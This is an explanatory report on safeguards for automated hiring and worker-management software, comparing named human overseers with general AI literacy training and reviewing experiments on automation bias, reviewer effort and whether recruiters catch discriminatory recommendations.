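# Named human overseers and general AI literacy training as safeguards in automated hiring and performance management

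## How software decides about applicants and workers, and two ways to keep people in charge

Employers use software to sort job applicants, measure how people work, and recommend who should be warned or dismissed. An automated decision system is any software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about an applicant or worker. Some of these systems use machine learning, while others apply simple, fixed rules.

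Proposals for controlling such systems often rely on two safeguards. The first is a designated overseer, a particular person who watches over the system with stated powers and duties. In a mid-sized firm, this might be a named recruitment manager who can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist and switch off the scoring tool when it goes wrong. The second is AI literacy training, which teaches staff in general terms how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them with care. This might be an hour-long online course for everyone, including payroll and warehouse staff, on what a language model is and why its answers need checking. A firm can use both safeguards, but they address different parts of the problem, which are easier to see by following the software step by step.

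### An applicant and a screening tool

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who answers interview questions on video. A transcription module turns her speech into text. (A system that reads CVs would instead parse the document into fields such as employer, dates and skills.) An evaluation module, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, uses the text to give her a fit score between 0 and 100. A hiring manager then uses the scores to choose whom to invite for an interview in person. A poor recording produces a faulty transcript, especially if English is not her first language, and this can lower her score for reasons unrelated to her answers.

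*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4.2 million real applications from pymetrics, a vendor that screens people through online games. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each model gives an applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so roughly 1,000 people per position scored below 0.5. At five minutes a file, a reviewer (anyone who checks an individual output of the system) would need more than 80 hours to check them all.

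That is why Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, although the software formally only makes a recommendation. They infer this from the volume of applications and from earlier research, since their own data do not show what recruiters did after the recommendation. The inference is also weaker for small applicant pools, and they cite earlier work in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking. Whether a system recommends or decides therefore depends much more on what people do with its output than on how the output is labelled.

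People usually enter this process after the software has screened out some applicants. A recruiter who reads the shortlist and holds the interviews is therefore checking only the applicants it let through. She may catch someone it rated too highly, but she will never meet those it wrongly rejected, such as the woman with the bad microphone.

### A worker and a performance system

Suppose software logs a warehouse picker's hours, speed and completed tasks, compares them with a target it has set, and ranks him on a leaderboard. Several slow weeks trigger a warning, and a few more trigger a proposal to dismiss him. The example is invented, but each of these functions is among the 15 uses that the OECD asked managers about in the survey discussed below.

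People can step in at more points here than in the hiring case. A supervisor who knows that the picker's scanner was broken can correct the record before it affects the score. A manager can decline to issue the warning, and a personnel officer can refuse the dismissal. If none of them intervenes, the picker can still appeal. Someone more senior could suspend the speed target for the whole site. California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software alone, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. The same article describes a lawsuit in which current and former Meta employees allege that the company used activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted ranking to choose people for layoffs.

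### How common the tools are

Estimates of how many firms use software to manage workers vary a great deal with the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that only allocates shifts, with or without AI.

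Tools that evaluate people matter most for discipline and dismissal, and the countries differ more in their use of them, at 90% in the United States, 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Tools to sanction poor performance were less common (14% across all the countries) than tools to reward good performance (23%). *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) gave a lower figure for Europe, a quarter of workplaces, but it covered only decisions by algorithm or AI that affect employees' working lives.

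The OECD survey covers the management of existing workers but not recruitment, and the figures on hiring are less reliable. Bommasani and colleagues repeat an earlier study's claim that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a résumé company, in which 65% said that AI rejects applicants before any human review. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for an exact share, but it does suggest that unseen rejections like those in the pymetrics data have continued since 2022.

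In an OECD survey, 28% of managers who use these tools reported unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, the most common complaint. Nearly 90% said their firm had some measure in place, most often guidelines. The OECD's list of measures includes audits, complaint channels and an ethics officer or board, but not a person who can overturn a decision or a course for staff, so the survey doesn't show how many firms have either.

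### Override, halt and the timing of review

Overriding a system means replacing its output in one case with a different decision, while halting it means stopping the system, or one use of it, for all further cases. Gaube and colleagues give these powers to different people in the video-interview example. The hiring manager can ignore one applicant's score and judge her independently. A technician who monitors the system's overall performance, or a compliance officer who looks into fairness complaints, can stop the evaluation module.

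The split makes sense because an override needs facts about one person, while a halt usually needs evidence of a pattern that can't be seen in a single file. In the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants across all positions, a ratio of about 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning line. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Neither a recruiter reviewing one application nor an overseer whose dashboard showed only the total could have seen this.

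An override also applies only at the employer that made it. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened people for more than one company, so an applicant whose low score one employer overrides may get the same score at the next. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would predict.

A factory robot is normally safe once it stops, but a firm that stops its screening tool still has 2,404 applications to review and a vacancy to fill. A working group on personnel management raised this problem at a 2025 seminar on oversight, and *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records it as unsolved, since nobody has quite defined a "safe state" for systems that do not run in real time.

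A person can review a decision before or after it takes effect. In the first case, someone looks at the file before the rejection email goes out or the picker loses his wages. Later review typically starts with a complaint, so it reaches only people who know that something went wrong and are willing to say so, and by then the firm may have filled the job. Its advantage is that the complainant can supply facts the system never had.

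### Four conditions for effective oversight

The seminar also produced a definition of human oversight, which Langer and colleagues describe as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce the risks sufficiently. This excludes people who watch but cannot intervene and people who sign off without watching. Gaube and colleagues, in a framework from the same seminar, add that oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. On that reading, a workforce's general awareness of AI's faults does not amount to oversight, however well informed the workers are.

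Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The hiring manager has it if she can move a rejected applicant to the interview list and the applicant then gets an interview. She lacks it if her objection goes into a comment box that nobody opens. Sterz and colleagues call such things pseudo-options.
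- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help. In the video case the manager needs to know that the transcript is full of errors. A warning tool that tracks transcription errors and audio quality would tell her; the bare score would not.
- **Self-control** is the capacity to choose a course of action and carry it through. A reviewer on her three-hundredth file of the day may have every power and every document she needs and still be unable to keep her attention on the page.
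- **Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the one available remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two duties collide.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for an outcome. An employer who appoints an overseer without giving her the means to do the job therefore has a named overseer who is not morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that such overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

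The four conditions come from conceptual argument, not experiments. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the thresholds open because how much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting. An auditor therefore could not use the list to pass or fail a personnel department. The list is still a good way to ask what a given safeguard could achieve.

### What an appointment can supply and what a course can supply

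Sterz and colleagues do not compare appointments with general courses, but their discussion of what helps and hinders oversight allows a rough allocation.

| Condition | Appointment with real powers | General AI course for all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, provided the software and the workflow let the overseer use it | No |
| Epistemic access | A right to ask for information, at most; someone must still deliver the data and the time | Knowledge of common faults, but not of this system or this applicant |
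| Self-control | Only if the post comes with a bearable workload | Perhaps some awareness of lapses in attention |
| Fitting intentions | A clear duty, and a chance to separate it from hiring targets | Concern about harm, without a duty to act on it |

The top row shows the main reason for appointing named overseers. A warehouse supervisor can finish a course with full marks and understand exactly why the speed metric is unfair to a picker with a broken scanner, but still be unable to stop the dismissal, because training doesn't change who has the authority to sign off on it.

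One objection is that training could in principle help with all four conditions, including causal power, as Sterz and colleagues themselves write. But they mean training for the person who does the overseeing, such as practice on a system's actual errors, so that the person recognises them later, and practice in the manoeuvres the job requires. This presupposes a post with controls, and a general course provides neither. Evidence that role-specific training works therefore does not automatically show that general courses do. Langer and colleagues count training among the necessary enablers of oversight, but not as oversight itself.

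The better argument for the course is that it helps front-line staff notice faults. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, these staff report faults to people who can act on a whole system, and staff who know that accents and bad audio spoil transcripts are more likely to send a useful report. A single overseer with a dashboard may wait a long time for that information. The report still has to reach someone with authority, so this argument supports adding a course to appointing an overseer, but gives little support to a course alone.

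Appointed overseers can also fail to act. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring case, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave a problem for the other to handle. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but they also suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful score stand because she cannot easily justify changing it.

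Both safeguards look weakest in the self-control row. Authority does not keep a tired person attentive, and when a system is reliable, even a rested person has little reason to look closely. This leads to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with too little checking.

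## Why reviewers stop checking accurate systems

The concept of automation bias comes from cockpit research in the 1990s, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated routes with automated aids. They used the term for the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as when a recruiter rejects an applicant with a low score even though the CV in front of her shows the required experience. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a supervisor never asks about a picker's broken scanner because the software raised no alert.

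In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether such lapses come from the automation itself or from ordinary inattention. She gave 80 students a simplified flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though Skitka had told them their gauges were always right and the aid was not. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

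In her follow-up study with 144 students, neither adding a second crew member to share the monitoring nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction reduced either kind of error. Telling students about both kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

Accountability also had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but those pilots did no better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the results suggest that an employer can't rely on naming an overseer in a policy document to make that person check.

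### When a check is worth the effort

Human-factors researchers often explain these lapses through attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This describes a recruiter with a full calendar fairly well. Dell'Acqua's working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), gives an economic explanation instead, in which a reviewer who is able to pay attention still stops checking when the effort outweighs the likely benefit.

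In the model, a candidate is either good or bad. The machine gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for good candidates. The machine's precision is measured by a number a. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows, the scores of good and bad candidates move apart. The reviewer uses the score to work out the probability that the candidate is good. If half of all candidates are good, the odds that this one is good are (s / (1 − s)) raised to the power a − 1.

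She can then accept the more likely answer with no effort, or study the file and learn the truth for certain. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and C is the effort of studying the file, measured on the same scale. Suppose C is 0.2. If the candidate is good with probability 0.9, following the machine is right nine times in ten, so studying the file would gain her only 0.1 on average, which is less than C. At a probability of 0.6 she would gain 0.4, which is more than C. In general, she studies a file only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C, which in this case is between 0.2 and 0.8.

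At a = 2, the probability that the candidate is good equals the score, and all scores are equally common, so the reviewer examines the 60% of files that score between 0.2 and 0.8. She follows the machine on the other 40%. It is wrong on about a tenth of those files, so 4% of all decisions are wrong. At a = 3, a score of one third means a probability of 0.2 and a score of two thirds means 0.8, so she examines only the files between those scores, about 26% of the total.

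| Machine precision (a) | Machine alone is right | Reviewer examines | Joint accuracy | Reviewer's payoff (accuracy minus effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% of files | 100% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | about 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |

With these numbers, joint accuracy is lowest (about 95.6%) when the machine alone is right roughly 80% of the time, and it returns to 100% only as the machine becomes perfect. The reviewer's payoff, however, rises at every step in the table. She lets errors through because they matter less to her than the effort she saves, not because she is lazy. The rejected applicant might weigh the errors and the effort differently.

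All the errors in this example are in files where the machine's confidence was high, because she did not open those files. Errors increase when checking is harder. If C doubles to 0.4 because she is tired or has 300 files to finish by Friday, she examines only 20% of files at a = 2, and joint accuracy falls to 84%.

The model assumes that a reviewer who makes the effort always decides correctly, so decisions are perfect when the machine is useless and the reviewer does all the work. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption for simplicity. He expects the same tension if effort only improves the reviewer's judgement, though the curve of joint accuracy would then look more like a J than a U, with the best results at the high end of machine precision.

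Allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes changes the model's conclusions as well as the shape of the curve. If her careful judgement is right 72% of the time, the machine is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the machine will be right in about 69% of the cases where they disagree. A reviewer who always trusts herself will therefore make decisions less accurate by checking. The model also implies that people who underrate a machine reach better joint decisions, but this holds only if their own checks never fail.

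### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his theory on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform at an average of about $40 an hour. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to call for an interview. He told them to consider only mathematical ability, because he had built the applications from an OECD survey that measured respondents' mathematical skills. He therefore had a right answer for every applicant, which studies of hiring usually lack. He also paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

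Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that was always right. The instructions stated how accurate each tool was. Recruiters first judged four applications without AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main test was the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

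The table adds his estimated effect for each tool to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | Weaker tool (75%) | Better tool (85%) | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy counting confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
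| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The clearest result concerns time. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no tool, half as long again. Those with the better tool took about as long as those with none, and they opened about as many sections of each application. So the paper's title oversells its data a little. A tool that people knew to be mediocre made them slow down, but a good one did not measurably make them work less than they would have without any software. (The groups' numbers of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, differed too little to rule out chance.)

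The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Recruiters with the weaker tool made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the better tool, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The second measure, which gives more credit for right decisions made with confidence, shows a borderline difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Dell'Acqua writes that he registered both measures in advance.

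He also writes in his abstract that recruiters who had the weaker tool learned and improved. But they led the unaided group by about three points in both halves of the main phase, so any learning probably happened during the practice rounds.

Experienced recruiters accounted for much of the pattern. They gained three points from the weaker tool and one from the better tool, compared with experienced recruiters who had no AI. The perfect tool added 11 points for them and 17 for less experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people being more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it's excellent. An employer who picks a veteran as a reviewer therefore gets someone who will disagree with the software more, whether or not the software is right.

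### Would the tool have done better alone?

In *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick describes the experiment and claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, checks that claim against the paper's figures, which don't support it. By his reading, recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker tool and 74% with the better one, so the three groups did about equally well.

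Collins thinks it is more telling to compare the recruiters' results with those of the tools alone. Recruiters using the weaker tool were right 75% of the time, no more often than the tool would have been without them. The better tool would have been right on 85 applications in 100 by itself, but recruiters using it were right on only about 74. Their harmful overrides, which replaced a right recommendation with a wrong decision, must therefore have outnumbered their corrective overrides, which did the reverse, by about 11 per 100 applications.

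The rate at which recruiters followed the tool allows a rough estimate of how many overrides were harmful and how many were corrective. If they overrode 26 recommendations in 100, about 18 of the overrides were harmful and 8 were corrective. They then let through about half of the tool's 15 errors, as one would expect of people who had stopped checking. But people who had stopped checking would not have changed 18 right answers to wrong ones. The estimate is only approximate, because the same calculation for the weaker tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided. The net loss of 11 right answers does not depend on this estimate.

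Collins also doubts that the difference between the two tools would replicate. The instructions for the better tool said that it had performed "very well" rather than "well" and made "a few" mistakes rather than "some", so it is unclear whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or to the wording. If they responded to the wording, an employer could keep reviewers alert by describing a good tool more modestly. He suspects that the result on accuracy is a fluke, because the treatments differed only slightly and the p-value was close to the usual threshold. He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort, and the figures support this, at least for time.

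Dell'Acqua's remedy is to take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He's probably right about this task, but few decisions about applicants or workers resemble it. He knew that his tool was 85% accurate because he had test scores for everyone. An employer seldom has equivalent data, because it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also had only a short file to work from, whereas the warehouse supervisor may know that the scanner was broken. A reviewer who has facts that the software lacks can correct errors that the file alone wouldn't reveal.

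### What studies since 2025 add

No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article by Dell'Acqua and others, still lists it as a 2022 working paper, as does *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's 2026 retrospective on the study. The institute advises designing the work to keep people engaged, for example by prompting them to form a view before they see the recommendation, rather than buying worse software. The experiment did not test any such design.

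Newer experiments on other kinds of work support part of Dell'Acqua's model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave online fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the reviewer in the model does, but they also gave its estimate too little weight. Moehring says in an interview (Krass 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone.

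The researchers attribute people's tendency to save effort yet still refuse to follow the machine to overrating their own information, so that a quick look leaves them more confident than it should. Something similar would explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who spent under 20 seconds on a file with the better tool, still overruled it about a quarter of the time. If so, reviewers who often disagree with the software are not necessarily checking carefully.

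Moehring describes a different bias in a study of more than 225 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but on average its predictions did not improve their assessments. They became more accurate when the AI's prediction was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Part of the problem was that they treated the prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. A recruiter who reads a CV and then sees a score computed from it could easily make the same mistake and count the same evidence twice.

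Reviewers also respond to how much work a disagreement causes them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people evaluated suggestions from an AI. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. In the terms of Dell'Acqua's model, corrections add to the effort of disagreeing with the machine, though that effort comes after the check. The result supports Sterz and colleagues' worry about overseers who must file a report after every override. Participants who were sceptical of AI also detected errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

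Social pressure can also make people rely too little on an accurate system. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers used an AI that was right 85% of the time, more often than any of them was alone. All of them improved with its help, and some beat its 85%. When others could see how much they relied on the AI, however, the number who beat it fell by a quarter. People apparently held back from good advice to avoid looking dependent on it, so an employer who watches reviewers for signs of rubber-stamping (approving cases without really examining them) might get some overrides made only for show.

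Those workers are also a counter-example to Collins's broader claim that a person with a good algorithm will still do worse than the algorithm alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides another, from a question-answering game in which people worked with more than one AI. The teams got 81.7% of answers right, while the people alone got just over a third, and using each team's best AI for every question would have given about three quarters. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from everything the AIs had proposed, so people helped mainly by choosing well among the AIs' answers, which a recruiter with a single score for each applicant cannot do.

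*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon (2025) that more reliable AI can make human vigilance harder to reward. For example, a reviewer who checks every file will regularly find errors if the tool is wrong once in 20 files, but she may go a week without finding one if it's wrong once in 200. Her employer would then have to pay for 200 careful checks to get one correction, and in most weeks her results would look the same as those of a colleague who had approved everything unread.

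One answer is to have people check only the cases where the AI is uncertain. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy did this and let the AI decide the rest. People also saw the AI's prediction, but this added a negligible gain once the work was split. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a similar division with 475 people who checked facts in a set of 1,918 examples, and the combination was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's label and its confidence, by contrast, led them to rely on it too much.

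In hiring, the same division carries a particular risk because it formally removes people from the confident cases, where all the errors were in the worked example of Dell'Acqua's model. A garbled transcript can give an applicant a very low score, which the software may treat as a clear rejection. Researchers can count such errors because they have the right answers, but an employer has to look for them, for instance by having someone review a random sample of the files the software confidently rejected.

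## Whether reviewers catch discriminatory recommendations

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to recognise than a garbled transcript, which is visible to anyone who reads a sample of the software's confident rejections. If a tool marks women down slightly, most of the women it rejects will have the same ordinary weaknesses as many rejected men, so no single file will look wrong. Two experiments and a study of real recruiting records suggest how much protection a human reviewer gives against such a tool.

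### An experiment with equally qualified applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés online for 16 occupations. Half were well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half were low-paid, such as housekeeper and usher. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, whose names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled their race. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT-4o and kept the four for each job that human raters judged most similar in quality. The fifth résumé described a plainly unqualified candidate, to test whether participants were paying attention.

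Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose either two white men and one non-white man or the reverse. The researchers measured how often white men were the majority of those chosen.

Each participant did one scenario without AI and then three with simulated recommendations. A neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white applicant. A severely biased AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI favoured either white or non-white applicants, as often as three real language models had favoured white applicants when Wilson and colleagues used them to rank résumés.

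The table shows how often the AI favoured white applicants and how often participants did, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
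| Moderate bias for non-white applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias for non-white applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI or with a neutral AI, participants chose the two groups about equally often. The gap between 41.4% and 53.7% in the low-paid jobs was not statistically significant. Under severe bias in the well-paid jobs, they chose whichever group the AI favored about 90% of the time. Under moderate bias, their rates differed from the AI's by at most about six percentage points. These differences were not statistically significant, though that doesn't prove the rates were the same.

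Each participant saw only one severely biased scenario, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. An AI that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people follow biased recommendations when they have no particular reason to suspect bias. It is weaker evidence of what they would do after a month with the same tool.

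AI recommendations could influence participants even when they rated the advice poorly. When the AI recommended only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants who called its advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants than when they had no AI. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar bias is easier to resist. Both results come from an exploratory analysis, so they need further testing.

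The researchers also tried an implicit association test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. People sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and the test measures whether they are quicker when, for example, white identities and high status share a key. Some participants took it before screening résumés and others afterwards. According to the abstract, taking it first can raise the selection of applicants who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. In the well-paid jobs, preference for Black applicants rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7%. In the low-paid jobs, preference for Asian applicants fell by 12.6%.

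The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between well-paid and low-paid jobs (p = 0.006). But no direct comparison between taking it before and after was significant, so the 13% is a trend that another experiment would have to confirm. The significant result is also weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI, because it concerned the kind of job rather than the kind of recommendation. Neither participants' test scores nor their familiarity with AI in hiring predicted their choices.

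The design probably made people look more compliant than recruiters would be. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the hire, and the four qualified applicants were equally good, so using the AI to break a tie cost nothing. The forced choice of three then turned even a slight preference into a majority. On the other hand, the researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant. The published results therefore leave out the 15% of cases in which people were paying least attention. (An error in the simulated recommendations cost them another 429, which left 1,526.)

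### Professionals who knew that the tool could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in human resources and half in banking. The results appear in a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and in a longer 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

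The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each personnel professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about loans.

A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, which favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. Gaudeul and colleagues told people which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The generic AI also showed a separate grade for each characteristic on the screen, so a woman could appear with a double minus beside her gender.

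The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted the fair one would have more influence. The professionals rated the two as equally fair when asked afterwards.

They didn't follow either one closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the rival's, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard advice from software, rather than automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's own news items are both accurate but emphasise different parts of the finding. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they followed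 it equally often whether or not it was fair.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, and those with the fair AI favoured neither sex. With the generic AI, the conference paper reports a preference for men. The longer report gives the same result in its summary, but its detailed analysis shows only a weaker preference for women overall, with a reversal among male professionals. Both versions find that the generic AI made people less likely to choose Italians.

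The professionals' own preferences also affected the results, about as strongly with AI as without it. The fair AI did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italian applicants. An employer that tests only its software for bias would miss this, because the bias enters after the software makes its recommendations.

Resisting the generic AI also meant choosing applicants who performed worse on average. The applicants personnel professionals chose had solved about 60 sums on average, compared with 65 for those the generic AI recommended and 61 for those the fair AI recommended. The difference is probably inflated, because the researchers had trained both systems on the same applicants. Professionals still faced the same conflict between fairness and performance as Sterz and colleagues' personnel manager.

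In interviews with 13 of the professionals, most resolved that conflict in the employer's favour. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues draw on these interviews in calling for clear rules on overriding and regular checks of the final decisions. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common such views are, but they suggest that the warning did so little because people were told that the tool might discriminate but not what their employer wanted them to do about it.

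People followed advice much more closely in one experiment than in the other, probably in large part because of the applicants they saw. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no good reason to prefer one qualified résumé to another. The professionals in the other experiment saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and had stated their own preferences before seeing any recommendation.

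Recognising bias may still help in some settings. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed they were biased. Noticing bias oneself may have more effect than reading a warning about it, though neither of the larger experiments tested this.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Results from real recruiting records are more favourable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. For each job, an AI listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could consult or skip the list, then search the database by hand, and finally contact about 15 to 25 people.

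Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by taking the share of women with a searchable CV who were contacted and dividing it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 means women were four fifths as likely as men to be contacted. For the AI alone, they counted its top candidates for each job, up to the number the recruiter had contacted.

| Source of the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
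|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, without human selection | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts taken from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts found in their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so the difference between the averages of 0.813 and 0.854 may come from the jobs rather than the method. The paper's text also reports this difference as 0.063, although the averages differ by 0.041, which makes its claim of statistical significance hard to assess.

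A comparison within the same jobs avoids the selection problem. In jobs where recruiters consulted the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, so recruiters removed part of the AI's skew. It is less clear how much of the remaining gap is unfair, because the ratio compares contacts with everyone in the database, including people unsuited to the job. For example, 81% of electricians' CVs belong to men, so if Jobindex handles many vacancies for electricians, the ratio will fall below 1 even if recruiters treat every electrician alike.

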